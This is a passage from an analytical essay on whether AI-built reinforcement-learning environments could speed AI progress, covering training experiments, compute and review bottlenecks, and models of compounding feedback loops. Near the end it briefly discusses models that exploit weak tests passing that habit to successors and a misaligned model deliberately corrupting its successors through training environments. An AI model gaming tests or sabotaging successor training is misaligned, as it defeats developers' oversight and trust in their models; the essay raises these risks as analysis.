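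Khatri and colleagues found that changing which problems a model sees, and when, mainly affects how fast it learns. Changes to the training method had more effect on the ceiling of its performance. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised that ceiling from 52% to 61%. A bigger model also helps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the larger of their two models needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to surpass the smaller one.

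This doesn't show that better environments only save time, because Khatri and colleagues' equation applies to a fixed set of training data, and they measured progress on 1,000 maths problems held back from that set. Their experiments on the order and choice of problems therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a developer adds new kinds of tasks.

*RLVE* provides better evidence on that question. Zeng and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems and was no longer improving much. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points. Training on the 400 new environments instead raised the average by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, roughly 22 times the gain per GPU-hour.

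The new environments improved the model after its gains from the old data had almost stopped, so they seem to have raised the level it could reach, not just the speed at which it improved. However, the gain was modest, and the model was very small. The high rate of improvement per hour also reflects the early stage of training on new environments, when gains are fastest, so it would fall as the model learned what it could from them.

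New environments can extend what a model can do only if the model sometimes succeeds in them. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the models usually solved more problems on the first attempt than before, but often fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. They had become more reliable at what they could already do, but no longer found some solutions they had previously found only rarely.

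The reverse happened on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model seldom solved. Training on maths raised its single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model can solve in practice, but here it did so by making rare successes more common. If a model never solves a task, the developer first needs an easier version, a hint or a better starting model.

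## How compute and other inputs limit the gain

When AI makes environments cheaper, a developer can train on the same environments as before and spend the savings on computing time (the *saving effect*), or train on more or better environments (the *expansion effect*). Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expects better methods of building environments to multiply the value of both the environment budget and the training compute. The saving and expansion effects can occur together, but a developer can't spend the same savings on both computing time and environments.

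### What the saved money buys

Suppose the savings buy 10% more effective compute. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that a fourfold increase in effective compute is worth about half a year of progress. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, the gain is

182.5 days × ln(1.10) ÷ ln(4) = 12.5 days

This is a one-time gain of 12 to 13 days.

The answer doesn't depend much on Greenblatt's conversion, which implies that effective compute grows 16-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. If training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, 10% more effective compute equals about nine days of growth at his central guess and six to 16 days across the range.

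Even 10% is probably too high. If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on environments and AI cut that by 90%, the savings would buy at most about 8% more compute for training, research and internal use, a gain of less than ten days. If it spent $250 million, the top of the range based on Wing VC's estimate, the gain would be two or three days. A developer that can't get more chips would have to wait for even these small gains.

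### A model of the expansion effect

Using more environments could matter much more, but nobody has measured by how much. A standard formula from economics shows what the answer depends on:

P = [s·E^r + (1 − s)]^(1/r)

P is the amount of useful training a developer gets, and E is the supply of environments, adjusted for quality. Both are set to 1 today. All other inputs, including compute and staff, stay fixed. The weight s is the *elasticity* of useful training with respect to environments at the starting point, which is the percentage by which P rises when E rises by 1%. If s is 0.1, a 1% increase in E raises P by about 0.1%.

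The number r determines how easily environments can replace other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r). When r is close to zero, this elasticity is 1 and the formula simplifies to P = E^s, known as the Cobb-Douglas case. Every tenfold increase in environments then multiplies useful training by the same factor. When r is −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the inputs are strong complements, so extra environments soon run into the shortage of everything else. The formula becomes

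P = 1 ÷ (s ÷ E + 1 − s)

However large E grows, P can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − s).

The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Supply of environments | s = 0.1, Cobb-Douglas | s = 0.1, strong complements | s = 0.3, Cobb-Douglas | s = 0.3, strong complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| 100 times | 1.58 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 1.42 |
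| Unlimited | no ceiling | 1.11 | no ceiling | 1.43 |

Ten times as many environments could therefore double useful training or raise it by only 10%. This gap widens as the number of environments grows. With s at 0.3, going from ten times to 100 times as many environments doubles useful training again in the Cobb-Douglas case but adds less than 4% if the inputs are strong complements.

A tenfold fall in cost doesn't necessarily raise E tenfold. In the earlier example of a developer with $10 million, the useful supply only tripled, so the first row of the table would apply.

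### Why spending may understate the value of environments

The obvious way to choose s is to look at budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If another dollar spent on environments improved the result more than another dollar spent on compute, a developer would move money from compute to environments until an extra dollar was equally useful on either. Each input's share of spending would then equal its elasticity. Known spending on environments is between about 1% and 8% of comparable compute spending, which would put s below 0.1.

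That reasoning assumes developers can buy as much as they want at the going price. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on environments and $950 million on everything else, and s is 0.3. Buying 10% more environments would cost $5 million and raise useful training by about 3%. Buying 10% more of everything else would cost $95 million and raise it by about 7%. Environments would be about eight times as valuable per dollar, so the developer would want many more of them. But if vendors can't find enough people to design and check good environments, the developer can't spend the extra money well, and environments remain a small part of the budget because they are scarce.

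Some evidence points to such a shortage. Barber and Denain's interviewees had trouble maintaining quality as they expanded, and Greenblatt thought supply would probably take some time to expand if it relied mainly on human labour. But the market has since grown rapidly, which suggests that supply responds to demand.

Budgets can also overstate s, because developers may pay a premium for exclusive use of an environment, which adds nothing to their own training. Better spending data might help, but Cunningham and colleagues found few estimates of what AI companies spend on data of any kind. A value of 0.1 is slightly higher than the budget figures imply, and 0.3 assumes a severe shortage of good environments.

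### From useful training to faster progress

P measures how much useful training a developer gets in a given period, not how fast capabilities advance. One way to convert between them is to treat a doubling of useful training as a doubling of effective compute. Under that assumption and Greenblatt's conversion, the tenfold row of the table corresponds to a one-time gain of between 12 days and three months of progress.

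Even that conversion may overstate the gain, because only part of a model's training takes place in environments, and pre-training on text would not change. But some environments might teach skills that a model could not learn from the old training material with any practical amount of extra compute. Effective compute is a poor measure of that kind of gain.

The lead would keep growing only if E kept rising faster than it would have without AI builders. Part of the lead might disappear. Greenblatt expects advances in generating training data to carry over less well than other algorithmic progress to models built several years later.

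### Compute for the new tasks

The model holds compute fixed, but a new task is useful only if the developer can afford rollouts on it. If AI cuts the cost of building a task from $1,000 to $100 but each task also needs $2,400 of compute, the same budget covers only 36% more tasks. If each task needs $160 of compute, the budget covers about four and a half times as many tasks as before.

A developer could instead build many more tasks than it needs and train only on the best, but finding the best ones also takes compute. If a developer runs a model ten times on each of ten candidate tasks to find one with a suitable pass rate, the search uses 100 rollouts, almost a third of the 320 that Mechanize assumes for training on one task. The search may still be worthwhile, because a model learns little from tasks that are far too easy or too hard.

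AI builders need compute as well. Writing a simple task costs cents, but the systems that design, attack and revise difficult environments may run much longer. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure covers all kinds of coding, not just building environments, and OpenAI didn't disclose the starting share, but the growth shows how quickly AI research assistants can increase their use of a developer's chips.

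### Experiments to learn which environments help

Pass rates show whether a model can learn from a task, but not whether the training improves its performance on other tasks. To find out, a developer has to train one model with the new environments and another without them, then compare the two.

Suppose AI proposes ten new kinds of environment. Testing each kind separately, plus a baseline run, takes 11 experiments. Because training on one kind of work can help or hurt performance on another, the developer may also want to test every pair, which adds 45. If each experiment uses 1% of the compute of the final training run, all 56 use 56% as much compute as that run. With 100 kinds of environment, the same plan would take 5,051 experiments. Nobody would run them all, so the developer has to guess which combinations matter.

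Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and they classify the rest as experimental. The estimate doesn't show how much of that experimental compute developers use to test environments, but testing more ideas would increase demand for compute that is already in heavy use.

Small experiments cost less, but their results don't always hold at larger scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Ideas can also fail in small models but work in larger ones. Ho thinks training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, though the same idea became very important for larger models.

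Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, but their solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

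### Whether researchers can replace compute

More or better researchers might reduce the need for large experiments by choosing them more carefully, or they might produce more ideas that need testing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which by using past spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how each company's mix of research compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. As compute gets cheaper, its share of spending should rise if compute and staff are easy to substitute for each other, and fall if they are complements.

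Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, which means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.6% more compute per employee. An elasticity above 1 makes the two inputs substitutes, so plenty of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

However, this calculation does not account for the growing size of the models on which companies want to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated it using the number of experiments that a company could run on models close in size to its largest. By that measure, experiments had become more expensive, because model size grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could do little without them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible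 in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

Statistical noise alone doesn't explain the gap between 2.58 and −0.10. Even with the wider of the two margins of error that Whitfill and Wu report, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays below it. The result therefore depends on which description of AI research is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the simpler description were correct, adding model size to it should not have changed the answer. It did, which counts in favour of complements.

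The data are too weak to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the estimates, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be wrong, especially the second. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive.

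Past growth in compute is one reason to doubt that raw compute and researchers are strong complements. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a millionfold in a decade, while research staff have grown far less. If the two were strong complements, the shortage of researchers should have made additional chips almost worthless long ago, but developers still want more. This objection is weaker if the number of near-frontier experiments matters rather than raw compute, because much of the added compute went into making each experiment larger.

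Another reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because the developer will also use the method to train a more capable frontier model, and near-frontier experiments must then use more capable models too. A developer could instead test ideas on models of a fixed capability, but the results might not hold for larger ones.

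The ceiling on the gain depends heavily on the exact strength of complementarity. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the same kind of formula to AI research. With r at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Equal weights on labour and compute give nearly the same ceiling, 0.5^(−5) = 32. With r at −1 and the same weights, the ceiling would be 2. Davidson quotes Epoch AI researchers who knew of no good estimate of r for AI research. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves out the experimental bottleneck.

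Environment design may depend less on large experiments than other kinds of AI research do. A developer can find a broken grader without a training run, and the fault doesn't depend on the size of the model. But measuring how much a sound environment adds to the best model's abilities still requires training a model nearly as large.

### Human review and judgement

AI can also produce work faster than people can check it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review then became "a new bottleneck". The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. It warns that the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without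 AI, and Anthropic considers that estimate somewhat high too.

Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. If writing code takes 80% of an engineer's time and reviewing it takes 20%, making the writing eight times faster makes the whole job 3.3 times faster:

1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 8 + 0.2) = 3.3

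Even instant writing would make it only five times faster. This is the same formula as for strong complements, with time shares as the weights.

AI can take over some of the reviewing. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company calculates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People still have reason to review the changes too, since Claude would have missed the rest.

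Environments may need less human review than production code, because most broken tasks only waste rollouts, while a bug on a website can affect millions of customers. Developers can therefore accept a higher error rate, except for faults that teach a model to cheat, and leave more of the checking to AI.

People also still choose which skills to teach and which results to believe. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement by showing Claude past research sessions up to a decision and asking for the next step. Another Claude model then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. In 129 cases where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, it preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI advice could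 already prevent some mistakes, but replacing the researchers' judgement entirely would have made many good decisions worse.

Anthropic argues that this may not hold back progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, the main limit would be how many experiments a developer can run, which again depends on compute.

### Waiting for the real world

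No matter how many environments AI builds, some feedback can't be sped up. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Suppose an AI system builds 1,000 simulated clinical trials in an afternoon. A model can practise on them immediately, but it may take years to learn whether real patients respond as the simulated ones do. Old medical records help, but they only show what happened after treatments doctors gave.

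AI-built environments could speed up progress much more in programming than in work where the results take years to appear. A test can often show within minutes whether a program works, but a business plan may take a year to succeed or fail, and a badly worded contract may cause trouble only when the parties have a dispute.

### Whether data is the scarce input

These limits would matter less if good training material were the main constraint on models. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Epoch AI's Ho finds this partly convincing. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Over the same period, developers moved from raw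 web text to carefully filtered and AI-written material. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments. He also notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data would help explain.

Some of the evidence is less relevant to the best models because it comes from models that learned from more capable ones. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute.

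Another possible explanation Ho gives for the million-fold gain is that some inventions become more valuable as models grow. In one set of experiments, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small amount of training compute. With 30 times more compute, it was 26 times as efficient. If much of the measured progress came from using more compute with a few such inventions, better data explains less of it, and compute is harder to replace. However, the experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so applying the result to today's models requires a very long extrapolation.

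Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues as a reason to think that data won't become a bottleneck. The study found that most progress came from methods that let models learn more from the same amount of data. Ho now calls the finding weak, because small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed it. He also thinks the finding fits Millidge's view, since a model would appear to learn more from each piece of data if the data itself had improved.

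A stronger reason to doubt a lasting shortage is that developers can make more environments. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, whereas the supply of material for later training might be easier to expand and suitable for automation. Ho raises the possibility that better environments alone could produce runaway progress in AI software, though he doesn't know how likely that is and expects compute to be a strong constraint. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), he and Whitfill propose experiments that would separate the contribution of data from that of other improvements.

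Good environments could well be scarce today and plentiful once AI can build them reliably. If s is 0.3 and the inputs are strong complements, 10% more environments initially raises useful training by almost 3%. After the supply of environments grows tenfold, another 10% raises it by only 0.4%, while 10% more of everything else raises it by 9.6%. In the Cobb-Douglas case, 10% more environments would still add almost 3% after the tenfold increase.

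## How gains could compound from one model to the next

A model trained in better environments may also be better at building them, so its successor could learn from even better ones. SPADE ran this loop on a small scale, with one model designing games and learning from them in the same training run. The loop would be slower across commercial models, because a model has to build and check the environments and the developer has to train a successor on them before the next round can start. How much the loop adds depends mainly on how much the gain from each round increases the gain from the next.

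### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

Suppose AI-built environments raise a model's ability by one ECI point. The improved model builds better environments, which give its successor a further r points. (This r has nothing to do with the r in the substitution formula.) If every point gained produces r points in the next round, the total for r below 1 is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

| r | Total after 4 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
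|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 6.51 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 5.37 | 25.96 | no limit |

If each round's gain is 0.1 times the previous one (r = 0.1), an initial gain of 5 points grows to only 5.6 in total. If r is 0.5, the total is double the initial gain, and most of the increase arrives within four rounds. If r stays at 1 or above, the total grows without limit. If r began at 1.2 and fell by 0.2 every round, the gains would end after the seventh round, at a total of 5.2 times the first gain.

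The same multiplier applies to the pace of progress if something else, such as more chips, adds one point every round. Each round then brings that point plus r times the previous round's gain, so the gain per round settles at 1 ÷ (1 − r) points. An r of 0.5 would therefore double the pace for as long as the outside inputs continued, which would be a large speed-up but not a self-sustaining acceleration. No published study measures r for environments.

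### A model of the feedback loops

The economic model of Cunningham and colleagues is one way to think about the size of such loops. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data determine an AI model's capabilities. Those capabilities, along with human researchers and research compute, then determine how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves.

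Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.8%, and 1% more capability raises the flow of new improvements by 0.5%, the loop through capabilities has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

There is also a direct loop, because past improvements affect how easy it is to find new ones. They can provide tools for further work, but they also use up the easy ideas. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

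direct loop + loop through capabilities > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the flow of new improvements divided by the level already reached. If the level rises by 1% and the flow by more than 1%, the growth rate rises even though staff, compute and data stay the same. A direct loop of 0.3 and a capability loop of 0.4 add up to 0.7, so growth slows. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct loop alone has been well below 1.

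### How close the loop is to the threshold

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In one older estimate, efficiency triples each year. Research effort, measured by staff and computing capacity, has also grown about threefold a year, so the return is about ln(3) ÷ ln(3) = 1.

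The last factor comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. Scores rise by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms), or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute would. One ECI point must then raise research effort by at least

1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154, or about 15%

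Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its AI research 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure is cruder. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. A year later came the poll in which Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain in output. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

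ln(4) ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

The result is below the threshold, and the true average is probably lower still, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and research effort also includes compute, which a more productive engineer doesn't create. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4% per point. But each new point may have a larger effect than the last, so an average over 16 points could understate the effect of the latest ones.

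The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Ho's more recent central guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold, which would lower the threshold to 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort grew fivefold a year, with efficiency still tripling, the threshold would rise to 23%. Such growth is possible, given how quickly OpenAI's internal coding models have increased their use of its research compute.

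The paper also allows a rough cross-check. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more AI researchers of the same quality. If AI researchers' computing time made up 10% of research spending, a point would add only 1.5 to 3% to research effort. For a point to add 15%, that share, which developers don't publish, would have to be at least half.

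In a note on METR's website, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least confident in the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Adding environments to the model

In this model, developers already have their data. In a larger version, better AI models bring in more revenue, which pays for more data and compute. Neither version includes AI models writing their own training environments, although Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI systems could help design future ones.

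Adding that link takes two more elasticities. Let d be the percentage by which capabilities rise when the supply of useful environments rises by 1%, and let b be the percentage by which that supply rises when capabilities rise by 1%. Now suppose a better algorithm raises capabilities by 1%. The supply of environments rises by b%, which raises capabilities by another db%, which brings more environments, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − db), the sum from the start of this section with db in place of r. The condition becomes

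direct loop + loop through capabilities × 1 ÷ (1 − db) > 1

This illustrative extension is not part of the published model. It assumes that db is below 1 and that environments improve quickly enough to help the same generation of models. The 15% threshold falls to 14% when db is 0.1 and to about 8%, just under the 9% estimate, when db is 0.5. The threshold equals the estimate when db is about 0.44.

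With the higher of the two weights in the production model, 1% more environments gives 0.3% more useful training. If each doubling of useful training counts as a doubling of effective compute, db would reach 0.44 only if better models had increased the supply of useful environments about 36-fold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That is conceivable, since AI can now write simple tasks for a few cents. With the lower weight of 0.1, the increase would have to be about 47,000-fold. If environments and compute are strong complements, d shrinks as the supply grows, so a db of 0.44 would become harder to sustain even with the higher weight.

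Multiplying estimates of researcher output or algorithmic efficiency by 1 ÷ (1 − db) could also count environment work twice, unless that work is first removed from both. When Anthropic's researchers put their output at four times the normal level, some of them were presumably using Claude to build environments. Measures of algorithmic efficiency usually include any progress that extra compute doesn't explain, such as gains from better training data.

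### Loops between fields of research

Progress in one field can also speed up research in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors that make one another more productive.

Two fields, such as training algorithms and environment building, are enough to see the effect. Suppose a 1% advance in either field raises the flow of new advances by 0.6% in that field and by 0.5% in the other. Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But when both advance by 1%, the flow in each rises by 1.1%, and growth speeds up. If the effect on the other field were only 0.3%, the sum would be 0.9 and growth would slow. (These numbers are invented.)

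Davidson and colleagues add a second channel, in which higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two channels together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a singularity within six years.

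A singularity here is the point at which a quantity in the equations becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. The usual reading is that growth could be extremely fast until something outside the equations stops it. The six-year figure also assumes that software research is completely automated. Building environments is only one part of that work, so automating that part alone would not meet the assumption. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

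If AI research is fully automated, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts better training environments among software advances and cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for this return in three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

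Cunningham and colleagues used a return of 1, at which progress would continue at a steady pace after full automation. Modestly different readings of the historical record can therefore imply either no acceleration or a dramatic one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which is whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. But past growth came from human researchers, and a million AI researchers working at once might duplicate one another's work far more often.

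### How long each round takes

AI systems arrive in steps, but most of these models treat improvement as continuous, with every small gain feeding back immediately. Ord calls the time needed to complete one feedback loop the *generation time* and shows that it matters a great deal.

Suppose each round adds the square of the current level, and a round takes six months. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, then 6, then 42, and reaches 1,806 after two years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is always finite. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after six months, when the stepwise version is only at 2.

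Ord proves that a singularity is impossible if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, however large the gain in each round. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. For example, if the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, so no developer could keep halving the length of a round in this way.

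Work on environments may have a shorter cycle than other kinds of AI research, because a developer can keep improving the same model after pre-training. Chan and colleagues mention this as a workaround for long training runs. New environments could go into the next stage of reinforcement learning within weeks, whereas a new model architecture usually has to wait for the next full training run. But rollouts still take time, and the cycle could get longer as models improve if half-hour coding tasks are replaced by tasks that take a model days.

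### What weakens the loop

Further progress also gets harder. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines this with the gains in a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = share of the gain that survives × potential gain ÷ increase in difficulty

For example, one unit of capability could make the next round of research 30% more productive, but only half of that gain might remain after checking, testing and training. If the same unit makes further progress 10% harder, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 30 ÷ 10 = 1.5, and improvements grow from round to round. If it later makes progress 20% harder, the number drops to 0.75 and improvements shrink from round to round. In this model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing the number.

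Improvements can quickly become harder to find when AI does the searching. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' results come from a single run, but an AI system that builds environments could follow the same pattern, producing the obvious tasks first and then variations on them.

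Compute also limits every round. With a fixed stock of chips, each round's gains have to come from better tasks rather than more tasks. The loop could also keep producing algorithmic improvements that help only in larger training runs, without making models much more capable.

Environments also become less useful as models improve. Suppose a developer builds 10,000 useful tasks for each new model, and each model makes half of the existing stock too easy. The stock then levels off at 20,000 tasks, where the developer loses 10,000 per generation and adds 10,000. If AI doubles the rate of building, the stock grows until it levels off again at 40,000.

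Faster progress makes this worse. If new models arrive every three months instead of every six and the developer still builds 20,000 tasks a year, the stock levels off at 10,000. The developer would have to build twice as fast to keep the stock it had. Part of the loop's gain in building speed therefore goes into replacing tasks used up by faster progress.

Some parts of a training environment stay useful longer than others, though. A simulated hospital with thousands of patient records can outlast its first tasks, since a model can write harder ones for the same records. The methods for generating and checking tasks may last even longer. An AI builder that can easily add new tasks to existing simulations would lose much less of its earlier work than one that has to build each environment from scratch.

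Many gains don't make a model better at building environments. Training on travel bookings, for example, does little for its ability to write graders. If only a fifth of a developer's environments teach skills useful for building environments, an r of 0.5 for that fifth becomes 0.1 overall, and the eventual multiplier falls from 2 to 1.11.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to appear first in narrow capabilities, mainly in fields where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A developer's models could then get better at programming rapidly while improving at legal or medical work no faster than before.

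How much gains compound in environment building depends on the skills it requires. If it is mostly general engineering, one improvement helps in every field. If it requires knowing how nurses or tax lawyers actually work, a model has to acquire that knowledge field by field. A model may be able to get around this problem, because writing a good exercise often takes less expertise than solving it. It could write tasks slightly beyond its ability, learn from them and then write harder ones. This works only if the attempts can be graded reliably, and a computer program is easier to grade than a tax opinion.

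Errors can also pass from one model to the next. A model that has learned to exploit weak tests may write weak tests for its successor. Suppose each generation introduces new faults in 5% of its tasks and inherits half of the previous generation's fault rate. The share of faulty tasks then settles at 5% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10%. If each generation inherits the whole rate, the share rises by 5 percentage points every time and reaches 30% by the sixth generation. Outside checks interrupt this but make each generation take longer.

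Chan et al. and Ord both raise the more serious possibility that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could deliberately corrupt its successors. Training environments would be an obvious place to do it, because few people read them closely.

### Whether acceleration would start gradually or suddenly

In 2025, Greenblatt argued that a loop in which AI systems generate their own training environments could cause faster-than-exponential progress, much as automated AI research could. But he didn't expect the effect to be very noticeable in overall progress, and he expected any effect to build gradually. AI systems can help people make mediocre environments long before they can make excellent ones alone, so developers get some of the benefit early. He saw no particular reason to expect a critical threshold, though he didn't rule one out.

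He also guessed that a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build a new class of high-quality environments mostly on its own. He thought this was perhaps three years away, but expected substantial gains from automation before then.

In the contrary scenario, an AI system might be only moderately useful for the work that research staff normally do, but so good at mass-producing training environments that this ability alone starts a rapid acceleration. Surveys of staff productivity could miss this effect, because no employee would otherwise have written a million environments. The 9% estimate is based on such a survey.

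Simple arithmetic gives this scenario some support. If building a task takes ten hours of human work and AI takes over nine of them, the same staff can build ten times as many tasks. If AI then takes over 54 of the remaining 60 minutes, output rises tenfold again. The supply of environments could therefore jump when automation is nearly complete.

A jump in the supply of environments would not necessarily cause a jump in capabilities. If environments and compute are strong complements, the second tenfold increase in environments adds very little without more compute. Gains therefore seem more likely to start gradually while compute is scarce. A sudden start would be more plausible if developers had spare chips and a severe shortage of good tasks.

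A gradual start could still lead to a self-sustaining acceleration. In Burtsev's model, the change is hard to tell from ordinary progress when the reproduction number first passes 1. However much research a developer does, an improvement's effect can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least seven years to double if the number is 1.05, but could double in about ten months if it is 1.5.

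## Whether the gain is already part of the trend

Developers were getting better environments throughout 2025, and AI systems were already helping to build them. If this work is one reason capabilities have advanced so quickly, more of it may only keep the pace from dropping. Greenblatt made that argument in September 2025, and measurements since then allow a partial test.

### How steady trends absorb large advances

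In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. He was answering people who thought developers had spent heavily on compute for reinforcement learning but used poor environments, and who therefore expected capabilities to jump once good ones arrived. He sees a steady trend as the sum of many hard-won advances, many of which seem like a huge deal to the people working on them, and he thinks progress would slow without new ones.

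Suppose the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, 4 of them from better environments and 10 from everything else. If environments improve as much next year, they add another 4 points and the total is again 14. For the total to reach 18, environments would have to add 8 points while everything else still added 10. If developers achieved this by moving staff from other projects, and those projects then added 2 fewer points, the total would be 16.

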